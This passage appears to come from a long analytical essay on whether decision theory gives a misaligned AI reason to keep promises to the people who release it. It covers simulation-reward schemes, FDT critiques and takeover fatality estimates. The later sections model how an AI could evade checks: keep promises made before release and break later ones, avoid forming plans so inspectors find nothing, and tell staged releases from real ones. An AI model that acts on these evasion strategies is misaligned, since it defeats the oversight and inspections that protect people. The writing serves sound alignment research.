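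Matolcsi proposed a scheme that avoids both problems. The reward comes from a civilization that has aligned its AI and already controls a large part of a universe, so it doesn't depend on what the simulated AI hands over. The civilization runs convincing simulations of societies about to build advanced AI and watches what the AI does once it has taken over. To earn the reward, the AI must change its own code so that it will leave people free on Earth for at least a billion years, and it must do this before it becomes clever enough to find out whether its world is real. The civilization then gives it ten planets outside the simulation. If the AI doesn't cooperate, the civilization stops it but may still give it a server to run on.

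Matolcsi wanted every simulated AI to be glad to have been created, whether or not it cooperated. His reasons were mainly moral, but this also makes the scheme an offer rather than a threat. An AI that refuses is no worse off than if it had never been simulated, whereas a threat works by making refusal worse than never having met the person who makes it.

Suppose the AI values planets linearly and assigns probability p to being in such a simulation. By sparing Earth, it gains ten planets if it is in one and gives up one planet if it isn't, so it should spare Earth when 10p > 1 − p, or when p is more than one in eleven. At the same odds, simulators who wanted it to keep a promise of half the universe would have to give it five universes. The scheme therefore suits very small shares. It also doesn't involve a promise, since the AI is rewarded for sparing people who may never have bargained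 with it. Simulators could reward promise-keeping instead, but the AI would have to guess that they cared about promise-keeping.

The AI might lose more than a planet by sparing people if doing so delayed its expansion. Matolcsi cited an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that each year of delay puts about three galaxies permanently out of reach, or one part in five billion of the reachable universe. Rival alien civilizations could also claim territory in the meantime. Matolcsi estimated the total loss from a year's delay at no more than one part in a hundred million, and thought that enough people would want to cover it.

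Lucius Bushnaq replied to Matolcsi that an AI could do the same thing by simulating young AIs after taking over and letting them pursue their goals undisturbed. If AIs usually win, they can run far more simulations than people can. He also doubted that the number of simulations should matter. If two people might fight over a pie and one has only a small chance of winning, they may agree to give him a share roughly equal to that chance, and he can't enlarge it by simulating his opponent. Soares also thought that the simulations made no difference, and that only whether the survivors could offer enough mattered.

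Matolcsi accepted much of this for an AI that follows UDT. But he thought that the first AI to take over might reason more like a CDT agent, which ignores acausal trade. If such an AI believes that it is probably in a simulation, it has a reason to behave well that doesn't depend on FDT, because good behavior will cause the reward.

### People who survive elsewhere

According to the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, the world constantly splits into branches in which quantum events turn out differently. People may succeed in aligning AI in some branches and fail in others. In that case, Matolcsi's scheme is a trade in which people in the successful branches compensate the AIs that took over in other branches for sparing the people there.

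Soares doubted that the survivors would have enough to offer. A 20% chance of success does not imply that people succeed in 20% of branches, because facts that nobody knows yet may settle the outcome the same way in nearly all of them. If success would take about 75 lucky coin tosses, the surviving branches would have so little weight that everything they owned would barely secure one star for the failed branches. Branches that split off longer ago may contain more survivors, but those survivors also have many more failed worlds to rescue. They would also compete with other bidders, such as an AI in another doomed branch that might offer the paperclip maximizer two planets of paperclips for one planet of staples.

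Matolcsi and Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, replied that small accidents matter more than this suggests. A chance event 35 years ago could have determined whether a particular safety researcher would exist. If his work lowers the risk by even one in ten billion, that event changed the odds by far more than the roughly one in 4 × 10²² that 75 coin tosses would allow. Soares agreed that 75 coin tosses would very likely be enough if they started 50 years ago. His doubts were about branches that split off much later. Greenblatt acknowledged that trade would still be hard if only one branch in ten billion survived.

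The survivors would also have to want to honor the deal. Dai objected that people today have no way to bind their descendants, who will already be safe when the deal comes due. He compared them to an adult who vowed as a child to spend any fortune he made on comic books and action figures. Matolcsi answered that an adult might well honor the vow if it covered only a hundred-millionth of his money. Dai thought even this would seem like a lot to give up to people who had found a good use for every planet.

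The plan thus requires the survivors to do what the hitchhiker does at the cash machine. Anthony DiGiovanni, another commenter, agreed with Dai's objection but asked why Dai, as a supporter of UDT, expected his future self to keep following that theory even when it would rather not. Dai replied that he no longer fully endorsed UDT, and that his future self would follow it only if it still seemed right to him. But the AI doesn't need to be sure that the survivors will pay. If it thinks they are only 50% likely to, the minimum probability of being in a simulation at which it should spare Earth rises from one in eleven to one in six.

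### Shares small enough to be worth paying for

Greenblatt gave the main reply in defense of people getting a tiny share of the universe, in a review posted under Soares's argument. He agreed that decision theory would not get people a large share. But he thought Soares had set out to rule out even a tiny one, had drifted into arguing about half the universe, and had almost conceded the point when he returned to small amounts at the end. Greenblatt thought it somewhat likely that a misaligned AI would spend at least a tiny fraction of its resources, perhaps between a millionth and a trillionth, on what living people want.

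Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025) estimates that keeping people alive would probably delay an AI's industrial expansion by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources the AI could eventually reach. Preserving people only as digital copies of their brains might use about a trillionth. It gives a probability of about 85% that an AI would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, and about 70% that the AI would have such a motive and that the motive would be enough. It still estimates that about half of all living people would die in an AI takeover, because the AI might kill many of them while seizing power or want them dead for other reasons.

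A reader of these notes put the chance that an AI would care even slightly at no more than 10–15%. He thought there was about a 1% chance that people in other branches would give something in exchange, and a 5–10% chance that trade with aliens would be enough. He doubted that many aliens would mind losing humans in particular if a trillion other happy beings could exist instead.

These numbers are guesses, and Greenblatt's 85% includes the possibility that the AI itself cares a little about people. They also concern human survival, which the AI might allow without having promised it. A keeper who releases an AI in exchange for one planet may be asking for something that outside observers would have rewarded the AI for giving even without a deal. If she asks for half the universe, a motive just strong enough to make the AI give up a billionth of it won't make the AI keep the deal.

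### Choosing without knowing who one is

A commenter on Soares's argument suggested another way decision theory might favor people, but warned that the idea could be crazy. In the examples so far, an updateless agent sets aside what it knows about the world, such as whether a box is full. The commenter wondered whether a complete version of UDT would also have the agent set aside its knowledge of which agent it is.

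Suppose an agent knows it is equally likely to be a keeper or the AI she releases. If both value resources linearly and their gains count equally, the agent doesn't care whether the AI hands over half, because getting half in either role is worth the same to it as an even chance of getting everything or nothing. But a person gains far more from her first planet than a paperclip maximizer loses by giving up one planet among billions, so the agent would want the AI to leave people at least a small share.

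The reason that other observers give the AI would apply even if the keeper would have released any AI, so that r1 and r0 were equal. It would also apply to people who had received no promise, since how much the AI should leave them would depend mainly on how much they valued it. It would support keeping a promise of half the universe only if people gained more from that half than the AI lost by giving it up.

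The most direct objection is that an AI has no incentive to reason this way. By the time it can choose how updateless to be, it already knows its goals, and a paperclip maximizer won't get more paperclips by acting as though it might have wanted something else. A commenter who liked the idea still thought an AI could take over the world without adopting it. On that view, people would have to build the AI to reason this way from the start.

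It is also unclear how such an agent should weigh one set of goals against another. One critic imagined a world in which lollipops are easy to make and paperclips are hard. A lollipop maximizer tells a paperclip maximizer that it would have handed over everything if paperclips had been the easy ones, and asks the paperclip maximizer to hand over everything now. An updateless agent may have to agree, depending on how likely it originally thought each world was, even though it will only ever live in the one where it loses. The critic thought this let agents with easily satisfied goals take resources from the others. If the agent must also set aside its own goals, it needs some further standard for choosing between sets of goals. Another participant thought this would make UDT more like an ethical theory.

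Paul Christiano, who studied FairBot, was sure that he should commit to something like UDT from now on, but unsure how far back to go. He might return to what he believed when he first thought about these questions, or to a state in which he knew little about his own values or didn't even know basic arithmetic. *Pitfalls of building UDT agents* describes the appeal of going far back. A UDT agent honors every commitment it would have wanted to make, so it never needs to bind itself. If agents want to stop updating as soon as they can, designers may as well build them not to update at all. But a predictor might then repeatedly demand another $10 based on the same coin toss.

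Critics of UDT also doubt that an agent that starts with very broad beliefs could learn. In the discussion around *In defense of open minded UDT*, one critic argued that such an agent would give some weight to imaginary gods and end up obeying their arbitrary commands. The reply was that agents that do update can have the same problem. An updating agent might avoid apples all its life because it expects a god to reward it after death, and more sensible starting beliefs would fix the problem for both kinds of agent. A similar problem could arise with imagined observers, since an agent that takes seriously every being who might want it to keep its word must also consider those who might want it to break its word.

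*Geometric UDT* discusses a related conflict between making a superintelligence updateless and having it learn what people value. An AI that learns would ordinarily stop serving values it has found people don't hold, but an updateless agent may keep giving those values weight. Designers could avoid this by having the AI set aside what it knows about the world but not what it knows about its goals. A paperclip maximizer built that way would still choose its policy to get paperclips, so people would gain nothing from its setting aside what it knows about the world.

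## The view that the theory gives no settled answer

In all the arguments about what an FDT agent owes its keeper, r1 and r0 are numbers that the agent could in principle work out. Some philosophers doubt that r0 has a definite value when the keeper is only guessing. If they are right, the agent cannot use FDT to decide how to act toward her.

Even people who like functional decision theory (FDT) disagree about what it recommends when the driver who picks up the hitchhiker is an ordinary person. *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* (2026), a defense of FDT, holds that an FDT agent pays him, because people constantly reveal which rules they follow. Readers objected that watching someone's face is nothing like running her algorithm, so she shouldn't pay, no matter how often the driver is right. One commenter questioned this objection because her belief that she will pay may itself result from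 her algorithm. More facts about the driver wouldn't settle the dispute, because everyone in it agrees about what he does.

### Guesses that rest on signs

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill (2019) argued that most ways of predicting people don't involve anything like their algorithms. A predictor in Newcomb's problem might know that Scots tend to take one box and the English two. Or she might paint the transparent box the agent's favorite color because she knows he will struggle to leave it behind. On the most natural reading of FDT, these connections are merely statistical, as a connection with eye color would be, so the agent should take both boxes.

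Soares would accept the same verdict for a keeper who releases an AI because of who made it, or because it is polite. But MacAskill thought this verdict undermined the case for the theory, because the intuition that one should take one box never seemed to depend on how the predictor worked. Supporters could instead say that the predictor's guess does depend on the agent's decision, but they would then need to explain what this dependence is. Yudkowsky and Soares call that an open problem, and MacAskill called FDT a "promissory note" without such an explanation.

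Abram Demski, a decision theorist sympathetic to UDT who commented on MacAskill's draft, wasn't sure that an agent should take one box against such weak predictors. He also thought that a prediction based on nationality might depend slightly on the agent's decision. Suppose a tenth of Scots grew up with a certain fairy tale, which is part of why one of them takes two boxes. If he had taken one box, the others who read the tale might have too, and the statistics about Scots would have been slightly different. Similarly, if one AI were going to cheat, some of its maker's other AIs might be too. r0 then depends on how many of them we imagine changing, and Demski offered no rule for that.

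He pointed out that CDT also starts from a given description of what causes what, without explaining how to find it. That is true, but people can find causes by experiment. Demski granted that a method for finding causes may seem much more plausible than a method for finding the dependence FDT requires.

### Small changes in the keeper

MacAskill also argued that trivial differences would change FDT's advice. A condition like the smoking lesion might make people take one box and also, through some blind mechanism, put money in the opaque box. An FDT agent would then take both boxes. But the money might instead get there because somebody notices the condition, sees that it will make the agent take one box, and fills the box for that reason. This looks like a prediction, so the agent should presumably take one box. There are many cases between these two, in which the person who fills the box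 understands less and less of what she is doing, and the advice has to change somewhere among them.

An AI that has promised half the universe for its release can face a similar series of cases. In the first, a lock opens automatically when a sensor finds a pattern common in cooperative AIs. In the next, a guard opens the door when a light turns green, without knowing what the light means. Each later guard knows more about why the pattern matters, and the last one works out the AI's decision herself. If the AI should pay the last guard but owes nothing for the automatic lock, there must be two guards who are almost exactly alike, only one of whom it should pay.

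Demski replied that every theory that compares expected values has such switching points. An agent should prefer an act worth 1 to one worth 0.999, and a tiny change could reverse that preference. Under CDT, for example, if a coin determines which of two causal structures an agent faces, slightly changing the coin's bias can change which act is best.

This is a good reply if dependence comes in degrees. Suppose that each guard would release an honest AI 90% of the time, so honoring the deal is worth 0.45 to the AI, and that r0 falls gradually from 0.9 to zero along the line of guards. The advice switches where r0 is 0.45, and an AI that chose wrongly there would lose almost nothing. People would gain or lose half a universe depending on its choice, but that is no objection to the AI's reasoning. But if a guard either computes the AI's decision or doesn't, r0 and the value of cheating both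 drop suddenly from 0.9 to near zero. Yudkowsky and Soares wrote as though dependence could weaken gradually, but they gave no way to measure it.

### Which function a guess computes

MacAskill also used a variation on the example of the two calculators. A calculator from a foreign country works like an ordinary one, except that it shows a minus sign wherever the ordinary one shows none, and vice versa. If the minus sign marks negative numbers in that country, the foreign calculator computes the negative of each sum. If it marks positive numbers there, the calculator computes the same sums as the ordinary one in a different notation. MacAskill thought there was no deeper fact about which function it computes. He added that on most accounts of computation, a physical process runs many algorithms at once. If part of the American economy happened to match an agent's decision algorithm, the agent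 would have to imagine the economy changing along with its choice.

A keeper's guess can also be described in several ways. When she opens the door, we could describe her brain as working out whether the AI will pay, as checking whether it reminds her of an honest friend, or as registering how tired she is of guarding it. Each description fits what she did, but they suggest different answers about whether she would have opened the door if the AI had been going to cheat.

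The reversed minus sign is the easier part of this problem. Anyone who sees the foreign calculator's display can infer the ordinary one's by reversing the sign, whatever its makers meant by it. Likewise, relabeling the keeper's thoughts can't change whether she opens the door. The harder part is that nearly everything could be interpreted as running nearly every algorithm. Demski agreed that a satisfactory account must avoid this and that nobody has one yet, but he thought we need one anyway, for instance to tell which organisms are suffering.

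We could rule out some descriptions of the keeper by watching her. If she opens the door to every AI late at night, she is probably just tired. But these observations show how she treats different AIs at different times, while r0 concerns what she would have done with this one.

### Supposing that a function gives another output

Suppose the AI honors the deal. Then it is a mathematical fact, like the sum of 6288 and 1048, that its decision function outputs "honor" when given the information that the AI is free and payment is due. r1 is the chance of release given this fact. r0 is the chance of release if the same function had output "renege" on the same input, which is mathematically impossible. Philosophers call such a supposition a counterpossible. If the AI instead reneges, r1 is the value that depends on a counterpossible. One side of the inequality therefore always depends on an impossible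 supposition, and statistics about AIs that behave differently can't replace it, because those AIs run different functions.

Schwarz (2018) raised several objections to such suppositions in *On Functional Decision Theory*, drawing on his referee report on Yudkowsky and Soares's paper. Mathematicians reason from false assumptions in proofs by contradiction, but every conclusion follows from a mathematical falsehood. If the AI reasoned that way, it would conclude both that the keeper would have refused a cheat and that she would have released one. The supposition could also make the AI's probabilities incoherent, because the AI remains certain of elementary arithmetic, which implies that the supposition is false. MacAskill thought that a world where arithmetic came out differently would also have different laws of nature and perhaps no atoms, in which case there would presumably be no keeper.

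Schwarz also asked whether FDT's outputs in other problems would stay the same if its output in one problem were different. If an AI that imagines betraying its keeper must also imagine betraying other AIs that can read its code, it might honor its deal with the keeper because of what it would lose with those AIs.

FDT's answer also depends on whose output the agent supposes would change. Schwarz pointed out that Yudkowsky and Soares have an agent suppose that FDT in general recommends something else, which would change the behavior of every agent that follows it. In his example, a man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he values existing and has reason to think that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended having no children, the man might never have been born. If he follows FDT, he must therefore have children and be miserable, while someone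 following CDT avoids this.

This difference can determine whether an AI keeps its promise. The keeper described earlier understands FDT well but has never examined the AI in front of her. If FDT in general had recommended cheating people like her, she would have worked that out and refused to release the AI, so r0 is zero and the AI should pay. If this AI alone had been going to cheat, she would have released it anyway, so r0 equals r1 and the AI should keep everything. The facts about her are the same under both suppositions, so supporters of FDT would have to show which supposition is right.

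Kocurek argued in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* that FDT needs counterpossibles less often than its critics think. The phrase "the agent's decision algorithm" can refer to different functions in different possible worlds, much as "the winner of the race" can refer to different people. Someone who asks what would have happened if her algorithm had recommended reneging can just be imagining that she had a different algorithm. She supposes something impossible only if she is certain which function she runs and stays certain while imagining that its output changes. Such certainty is rare among humans, but an AI that can read its own source code may have it.

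On Kocurek's ordinary reading, r0 is the chance that the keeper would have released a different AI, one that was going to cheat. Such an AI is at least possible, but many different AIs fit that description. One might differ from the real AI by a single line of code that takes effect after its release, and she would have released it just as readily. Another might be treacherous throughout and show signs that she would have noticed. Until someone specifies which AI to imagine, r0 could be as high as r1 or far below it.

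For agents that do know their own algorithm, Kocurek described several existing accounts of counterpossibles. Some add impossible worlds and rank them by similarity to ours, and others use causal diagrams that include mathematical facts. He favored treating the supposition as a change in what the agent's words mean. This also helps with Schwarz's worry about probabilities. The agent may use "not" in a deviant way while it reasons about the impossible, but the theorist describing this reasoning uses "not" in the ordinary way, so the probabilities can still be coherent in the theorist's terms. Kocurek concluded that the problem is solvable but that the question of the best solution is still open. Which changes of meaning are reasonable depends on the context, so his approach doesn't yet give the AI a figure for r0.

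### "Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong"

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog restated the criticism more harshly in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026). He thought there could be no answer to whether Claude Opus 4.7's algorithm would have a different output if Claude Opus 4.6's did. He concluded that FDT gives no advice unless the predictor runs an exact simulation of the agent. No human keeper does that with an AI, so on his view FDT would give no advice about dealing with any of them.

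An obvious repair is to have an AI that hasn't yet decided treat its own output as unknown and ask how likely release is given each possible output. Demski thought that researchers had made real progress here with logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical claims that haven't yet been proved. But as Bentham's Bulldog pointed out, this makes FDT much like EDT. If a careful maker's AIs are usually honest and the keeper releases them for that reason, then an AI that learns it will pay has evidence that the careful maker built it, and hence that the keeper would release it. The AI would pay for the same bad reason that EDT agents give up smoking. Demski conceded that these conditional probabilities match FDT in some problems but not in general.

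Bentham's Bulldog also compared two predictors who always make the same predictions. One looks for a gene that matches people's choices 99.9% of the time, and the other runs a simulation. He took FDT to recommend taking both boxes in the first case and one in the second, though the method could hardly matter if the predictions never differ. One reply was that FDT recommends taking both boxes in both cases, because a simulation that agrees with the gene even when the person's choice doesn't is tracking the gene rather than the choice.

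The best answer to the charge that FDT is empty is that an agent can assume an output and work out what else follows, without deciding whether two algorithms are the same. Suppose that an AI plays the prisoner's dilemma against a twin written in another programming language, and the two languages differ only in that capital and small letters are swapped. Translating a program between them never changes what it does. So if the AI assumes that its own program cooperates, it can prove that the twin's does too, though neither is an exact copy of the other. FDT therefore gives advice about some inexact predictors. But nobody can write such a proof about a person's hunch, so the criticism still stands when the predictor is a person who guesses.

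### Pragmatic FDT

Pragmatic FDT, proposed in July 2026, does not use counterpossibles. An agent starts with the action CDT recommends in each situation. It then looks for another process whose behavior matches its own once the inputs and outputs are relabeled, as an ordinary calculator matches one with reversed signs. It can check the match by any ordinary means, from formal proof to common sense. If acting on the match would give it a better outcome than following CDT, it changes its policy accordingly. Otherwise, it follows CDT.

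This gives a definite answer for the crudest predictors. The agent finds no match with a predictor who goes by nationality, so it takes both boxes. Likewise, if a keeper released an AI because of who made it, in exchange for half the universe, the AI would keep everything. The agent takes one box when the predictor truly simulates it, unless it can reliably tell when it is in the simulation. In that case it takes one box in the simulation and both in reality, just as an AI might honor deals in tests and break real ones.

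The proposal is less definite about a perceptive person with good instincts. Its originator accepted that her prediction is really connected to the agent's decision, but thought that the agent would usually take both boxes and that she would predict this correctly. The AI would therefore usually break a deal with a keeper like this. But "usually" is a judgment about typical people, and the proposal has no rule for turning a partial match into a value of r0. Under the proposal, agents can also reach different verdicts about the same predictor if one is better at finding matches. An AI that found no match would in effect set r0 equal to r1, while a more capable AI might discover that the keeper's prediction was connected to its decision.

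Supporters of this view would also reject MacAskill's complaint about sudden switches. They would say the advice changes because the agent can exploit a match in one case but not in the next. This explanation means they can't claim that FDT's advice is independent of what the agent is able to discover.

### Commitments that change what others predict

Agents that can commit themselves do better when others observe them and treat them well in response. This advantage might lead an AI to honor deals in general, even without a theory of dependence, but an agent doesn't gain it from behavior that nobody can see. DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, agreed that a CDT agent has reason to commit when the commitment causes others to expect something different of it. He denied that it therefore has reason to act as though committed when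 this would change nothing.

If its keeper could read the change, a CDT agent would therefore change its code so that it must pay, but it would not do so if she would make the same decision either way.

A reader objected that agents don't know in advance which situations they will meet, so a CDT agent would either commit broadly to acting like an FDT agent or end up with less. DiGiovanni replied that he meant agents who are asked to pay before they have had a chance to commit. He conceded that acting like an FDT agent everywhere might be the simplest rule to learn from cases where commitments helped, but he expected selection to work against the habit if it led to losses elsewhere. That seems right for losses that arise during training. But a deal that gives an AI control of the universe comes after any such selection has ended, so an AI that had learned to honor deals too broadly might still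 honor this one.

DiGiovanni also doubted that people's faces make everyday life resemble Newcomb's problem. He thought that seriously considering a betrayal causes the expression that makes others distrustful. Once someone knows what she has been considering, she learns nothing more about how she looked from her final choice. By this reasoning, a freed AI that remembers its thoughts in the box has nothing to gain by paying. Another reader answered that controlling one's expression is never quite the same as being someone who definitely won't betray. A supporter of FDT would add that the AI's thoughts in the box came from the same function that now decides whether to pay. This reply relies on the dependence MacAskill and Schwarz find undefined.

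### What an AI that owes a promise has reason to do

These critics would mostly give the AI simpler advice. MacAskill held that an agent who is certain what each option will bring should take the best one. In his example, an agent must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn him to death, and the right one costs $100. A predictor who errs once in a trillion trillion times has left a note saying that she put the bomb there because she predicted he would take the right box. An FDT agent takes the left box and dies, because agents who would take it almost always find no bomb there. In a comment on the critique, Demski defended this as the best policy given the problem's stated probabilities.

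Bentham's Bulldog gave an example closer to an AI's promise. Everyone falls into a deep sleep, and a predictor wakes a person only if she predicts that, thirty years later, he will painfully cut off his own leg for no further benefit. Bentham's Bulldog thought it would be crazy for the person to cut off his leg, since he would already be awake. An AI that has left its box also already has the benefit, so on this view it should keep what it has rather than honor its promise.

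Like Parfit, MacAskill judged agents separately from acts. On his view, if an AI's keeper can predict it, the AI has reason while still in the box to become one that will pay, even though paying will be the wrong act. If she can't predict it, it has no such reason.

An AI that has bound itself to pay will do so, but Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, held that it blindly carries out an earlier plan rather than deciding to pay. He was somewhat sympathetic to the idea that a perfectly rational agent could bind itself, but he doubted that doing so in advance for every such problem would be worthwhile. A demon might give a million dollars to people who would take two boxes in Newcomb's problem, and those who had bound themselves to take one would miss out. A reader replied that such demons are rare and that people often reward trustworthy characters. That is a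 fair reply about dealings with people, but a confined AI might also expect to meet other AIs that would prefer a partner willing to betray its keeper.

*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as “commitment theory”* (2026) offers a compromise, accepting that paying is irrational once the hitchhiker is safe but proposing that he pay out of loyalty to his past self, who would have wanted to be committed. An AI could keep its word for the same reason. But it would still have to work out whether its past self would have wanted to be committed to this keeper, and the proposal treats how a merely similar agent would have responded as a separate problem.

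Schwarz preferred to change what agents want. Someone who cares as much about her twin's prison sentence as about her own will stay silent in the prisoner's dilemma, and a proud man may refuse to pay a blackmailer, though both follow CDT. To succeed in a world like ours, Schwarz would design a CDT agent that cares what happens to others. An AI that cared enough about its keeper would give her the share it had promised, however poor her guess had been. On his view, a paperclip maximizer that had not bound itself and did not care about her would have no reason to give her anything.

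## What a guess from past behavior depends on

People who can't follow an AI's reasoning may still know who built it, how it has behaved and what it promised, and they may be able to examine some of its workings. Any of this evidence can help them guess accurately whether it will keep its word. But under FDT and UDT, their guess gives the AI a reason to keep its word only if they would have guessed differently had the AI been going to break it.

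To apply this test, we can think of the AI's policy as a list of what it does in each situation. One entry is what it does when it is free and payment is due. Other entries cover its routine work and its answers to questions about its plans. The AI can change one entry without changing the others, so the result of the test depends on which entries affect people's guess.

### Four grounds for a guess

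Someone may trust an AI because of its kind, for example because most AIs from the same developer have kept their word. This guess depends on the developer's methods and on how the other AIs behaved, but not on anything on this AI's list. The exception is when the other AIs are copies running the same decision function. Suppose a copy once received some computing time in return for part of its earnings, and paid when nobody could have made it pay. If an FDT agent supposes that it breaks that sort of deal, it must also suppose that the copy broke it, and that people would therefore trust it less. But its decision function can still give different answers for a deal over computing time and a deal over half the universe. Someone may also work out what any agent of this kind would decide, as Yudkowsky thought Dai was doing in 2009. She is then using more than a track record, because her guess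 may depend on the decision function itself.

A guess from past behavior depends on what the AI did while people were watching and could still shut it down. A good judge of character expects an agent to keep acting as it has so far. If the AI acts out of character once, after its release, her guess will have been wrong. But she would have guessed the same either way, because the later act changes nothing she saw beforehand.

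A guess from stated intentions depends on what the AI says when asked whether it will pay. If the AI is honest and predicts itself correctly, its answer matches what it will do, so even a keeper who believes whatever people say can hold it to the deal. An AI that lies whenever lying is useful will say yes whether or not it will pay.

A guess based on inspection can depend more directly on whether the AI will pay. Soares and Fallenstein imagined an AI in a prisoner's dilemma with its own programmers, who know its inner workings well enough to predict with 90% accuracy whether it will cooperate. They pointed out that the AI then faces a problem like Newcomb's, even though the programmers predict imperfectly. If these programmers released only AIs that they expected to pay, r1 would be 0.9 and r0 would be 0.1. The AI should then keep any promise to pay less than eight ninths of its gains. But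 inspectors may find only general signs of a careful developer or a cooperative temperament, which are no better than knowing the AI's kind.

| Ground for the guess | What the guess responds to | Would a coming betrayal change it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The AI's kind | The developer's methods and the behavior of similar AIs | No, unless people have seen copies in the same situation |
| Past conduct | What the AI does while people can still respond | No |
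| Stated intentions | What the AI answers when asked | Only if the AI is honest and knows what it will do |
| Inspection | Whatever the inspectors can read in its workings | Only if they can read the relevant part |

### A promise before release and a promise after it

Suppose people try an AI out on routine work before deciding whether to release it. During the trial it makes many small promises, which people can check while they can still shut it down. They release it with probability 0.9 if it keeps all these early promises and 0.1 if it breaks any. Assume that breaking them would in itself gain the AI almost nothing. The AI has also made one late promise, to hand over a tenth of what it gains after its release, when nobody can force it to. It can choose among four policies.

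| Early promises | Late promise | Chance of release | Expected gains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keep | Keep | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Keep | Break | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Break | Keep | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| Break | Break | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The AI does best by keeping the early promises and breaking the late one. People decide on release from a record that is complete before payment is due, so keeping the late promise would not make release more likely (r1 and r0 are both 0.9 for that promise). Keeping that promise would lower the AI's expected gains from 0.9 to 0.81.

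The programmers who predict with 90% accuracy also release AIs with chances of 0.9 and 0.1, but they give the lower chance to an AI that will cheat them after its release. Here, the lower chance goes to an AI that misbehaves before its release. The programmers can therefore get the AI to keep a promise to hand over most of its gains, while people who go only by its record can't get it to keep any promise that comes due after release, however small.

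This is true even if a clean record is excellent evidence of honesty. An AI following CDT would also keep only the early promises, since they affect its release and the late payment doesn't. So people who judge an AI only by its record are no better off if it follows FDT.

An AI that wants to be released has a sufficient reason to keep its early promises, and this reason has nothing to do with the late promise. If it decided differently about the late promise, it would still have that reason and its record would still be clean. An AI that keeps its early promises out of a general respect for its word may be different, because if it were going to break the late promise, it might have broken early ones too.

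### What inspection adds

Now suppose that people also examine the AI's workings before they release it. Let d be the chance that this inspection exposes a planned late betrayal and blocks the release, and assume at first that it never blocks an honest AI. With a clean record, an AI that will pay can expect 0.9(1 − s), and one that will cheat can expect 0.9(1 − d). Honoring the late promise therefore pays when

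d > s.

The chance of release after a clean record cancels out, so it doesn't matter how much people trust the record. The inspection must catch more than a tenth of planned betrayals to bind the AI to a promise of a tenth, and more than half to bind it to a promise of half. If inspections are expensive and people carry them out only half the time, d, the chance of catching a planned betrayal, can't be higher than 0.5, however good the inspectors are.

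If d has a definite value, it can rise gradually as inspectors learn to read more, so the AI's reason to pay doesn't have to appear suddenly, as MacAskill feared it would.

Real inspections also raise false alarms. Let f be the chance that the inspection blocks an AI that was going to pay. An honest AI can then expect only 0.9(1 − f)(1 − s), and honoring pays when

d > f + s(1 − f).

| False alarm rate f | Required d for a promise of 0.1 | Required d for a promise of 0.5 |
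| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 0.05 | 0.145 | 0.525 |
| 0.2 | 0.28 | 0.6 |

Even if an AI promises only a tenth, inspectors must block AIs that plan to break the promise more often than AIs that plan to keep it. Inspectors who tossed a coin would stop half of each group, so planning to keep the promise would not improve an AI's chances of passing.

An inspection with a high rate of false alarms can still be useful. Inspectors who block 80% of honest AIs and 90% of treacherous ones can bind an AI to a promise of up to half, because a treacherous AI is only half as likely to pass as an honest one. But they also turn away four out of five AIs that would have kept their promise.

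The AI can also lower d by not making a plan. If it doesn't think about the late promise until it is free, the inspectors have no planned betrayal to find. They must work out what it would decide, which is much harder than finding a decision it has already made. So an AI that expects to break the promise once it thinks about it has a reason to put off thinking about it until it is free.

### When the AI cannot tell the promises apart

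But if the AI can't tell early situations from late ones, it must either keep all its promises or break them all. Keeping them all is worth 0.81 and breaking them all is worth 0.1, so it should keep them all, including the late one. The same is true of an AI that can tell the difference but can't act on it, perhaps because it follows a simple rule about promises and can't add an exception.

People could try to put an AI in this position by staging its release. They would make it believe it was free, watch whether it kept its promise, and treat a betrayal like any other broken early promise. Let k be the chance that the AI recognizes a staged release and behaves well in it, and assume that it never mistakes the real release for a staged one. If it cheats whenever it believes it is free, its expected payoff is 0.9k + 0.1(1 − k). With a late promise of a tenth, this is better than honoring the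 promise only if k is above about 89%. If people stage ten releases and the AI's mistakes are independent, it must have a nearly 99% chance of recognizing each one for cheating to be better. With a late promise of half, the thresholds fall to about 44% for one staged release and 92% for each of ten.

But this calculation assumes that the AI must decide at once. A freed AI could keep its promise while it had any doubt about whether it was being tested, and stop once it was sure that it wasn't. After a real takeover, it would keep gathering evidence that the takeover was real, because it could explore far more of the world than people could fake. People would therefore do better to ask for something the AI must do immediately and can't reverse, like the change to its own code that Matolcsi's simulators require.

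The AI also has a reason to learn to tell the situations apart, since doing so would raise its expected value from 0.81 to 0.9. It would remain unable to tell them apart only if it couldn't learn to, or if people would notice it learning and refuse to release it.

Some kinds of training would teach it the difference. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues studied reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, in settings where others respond to the learner's general policy, as other drivers may react to how a self-driving car usually drives. They proved that an agent that learns the value of each act can't settle on a policy unless every act it chooses is the best one given that policy. Keeping a late promise fails this condition, because if people release the AI because its policy is to pay, it would do better not to pay once it is free. An AI that practiced late promises in this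 kind of training, and could recognize them, would not settle on keeping them, even where d is greater than s and FDT favors paying. An AI that had practiced only early promises might keep the late one out of habit.

### When the AI can work out the guess

So far the AI has considered how a person's guess would have varied with its policy. But a superintelligent AI might be able to calculate the guess by simulating that person. Decision theorists call this problem "agent simulates predictor".

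In the version with Newcomb's boxes, the agent has far more computing power than the predictor. It simulates her and learns whether she filled the opaque box. Having calculated her prediction, the agent treats it as fixed and takes both boxes. The predictor can't simulate the agent, but she can foresee in general terms that it will reason this way, so she leaves the box empty. A less powerful agent that couldn't simulate her might have taken one box and found the million.

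She left the box empty because of how she expected this agent to reason, so her prediction is not like a rock with "defect" written on it, even though the agent treats it as fixed. If the agent had been going to ignore the result of its simulation, she might have foreseen that too and filled the box.

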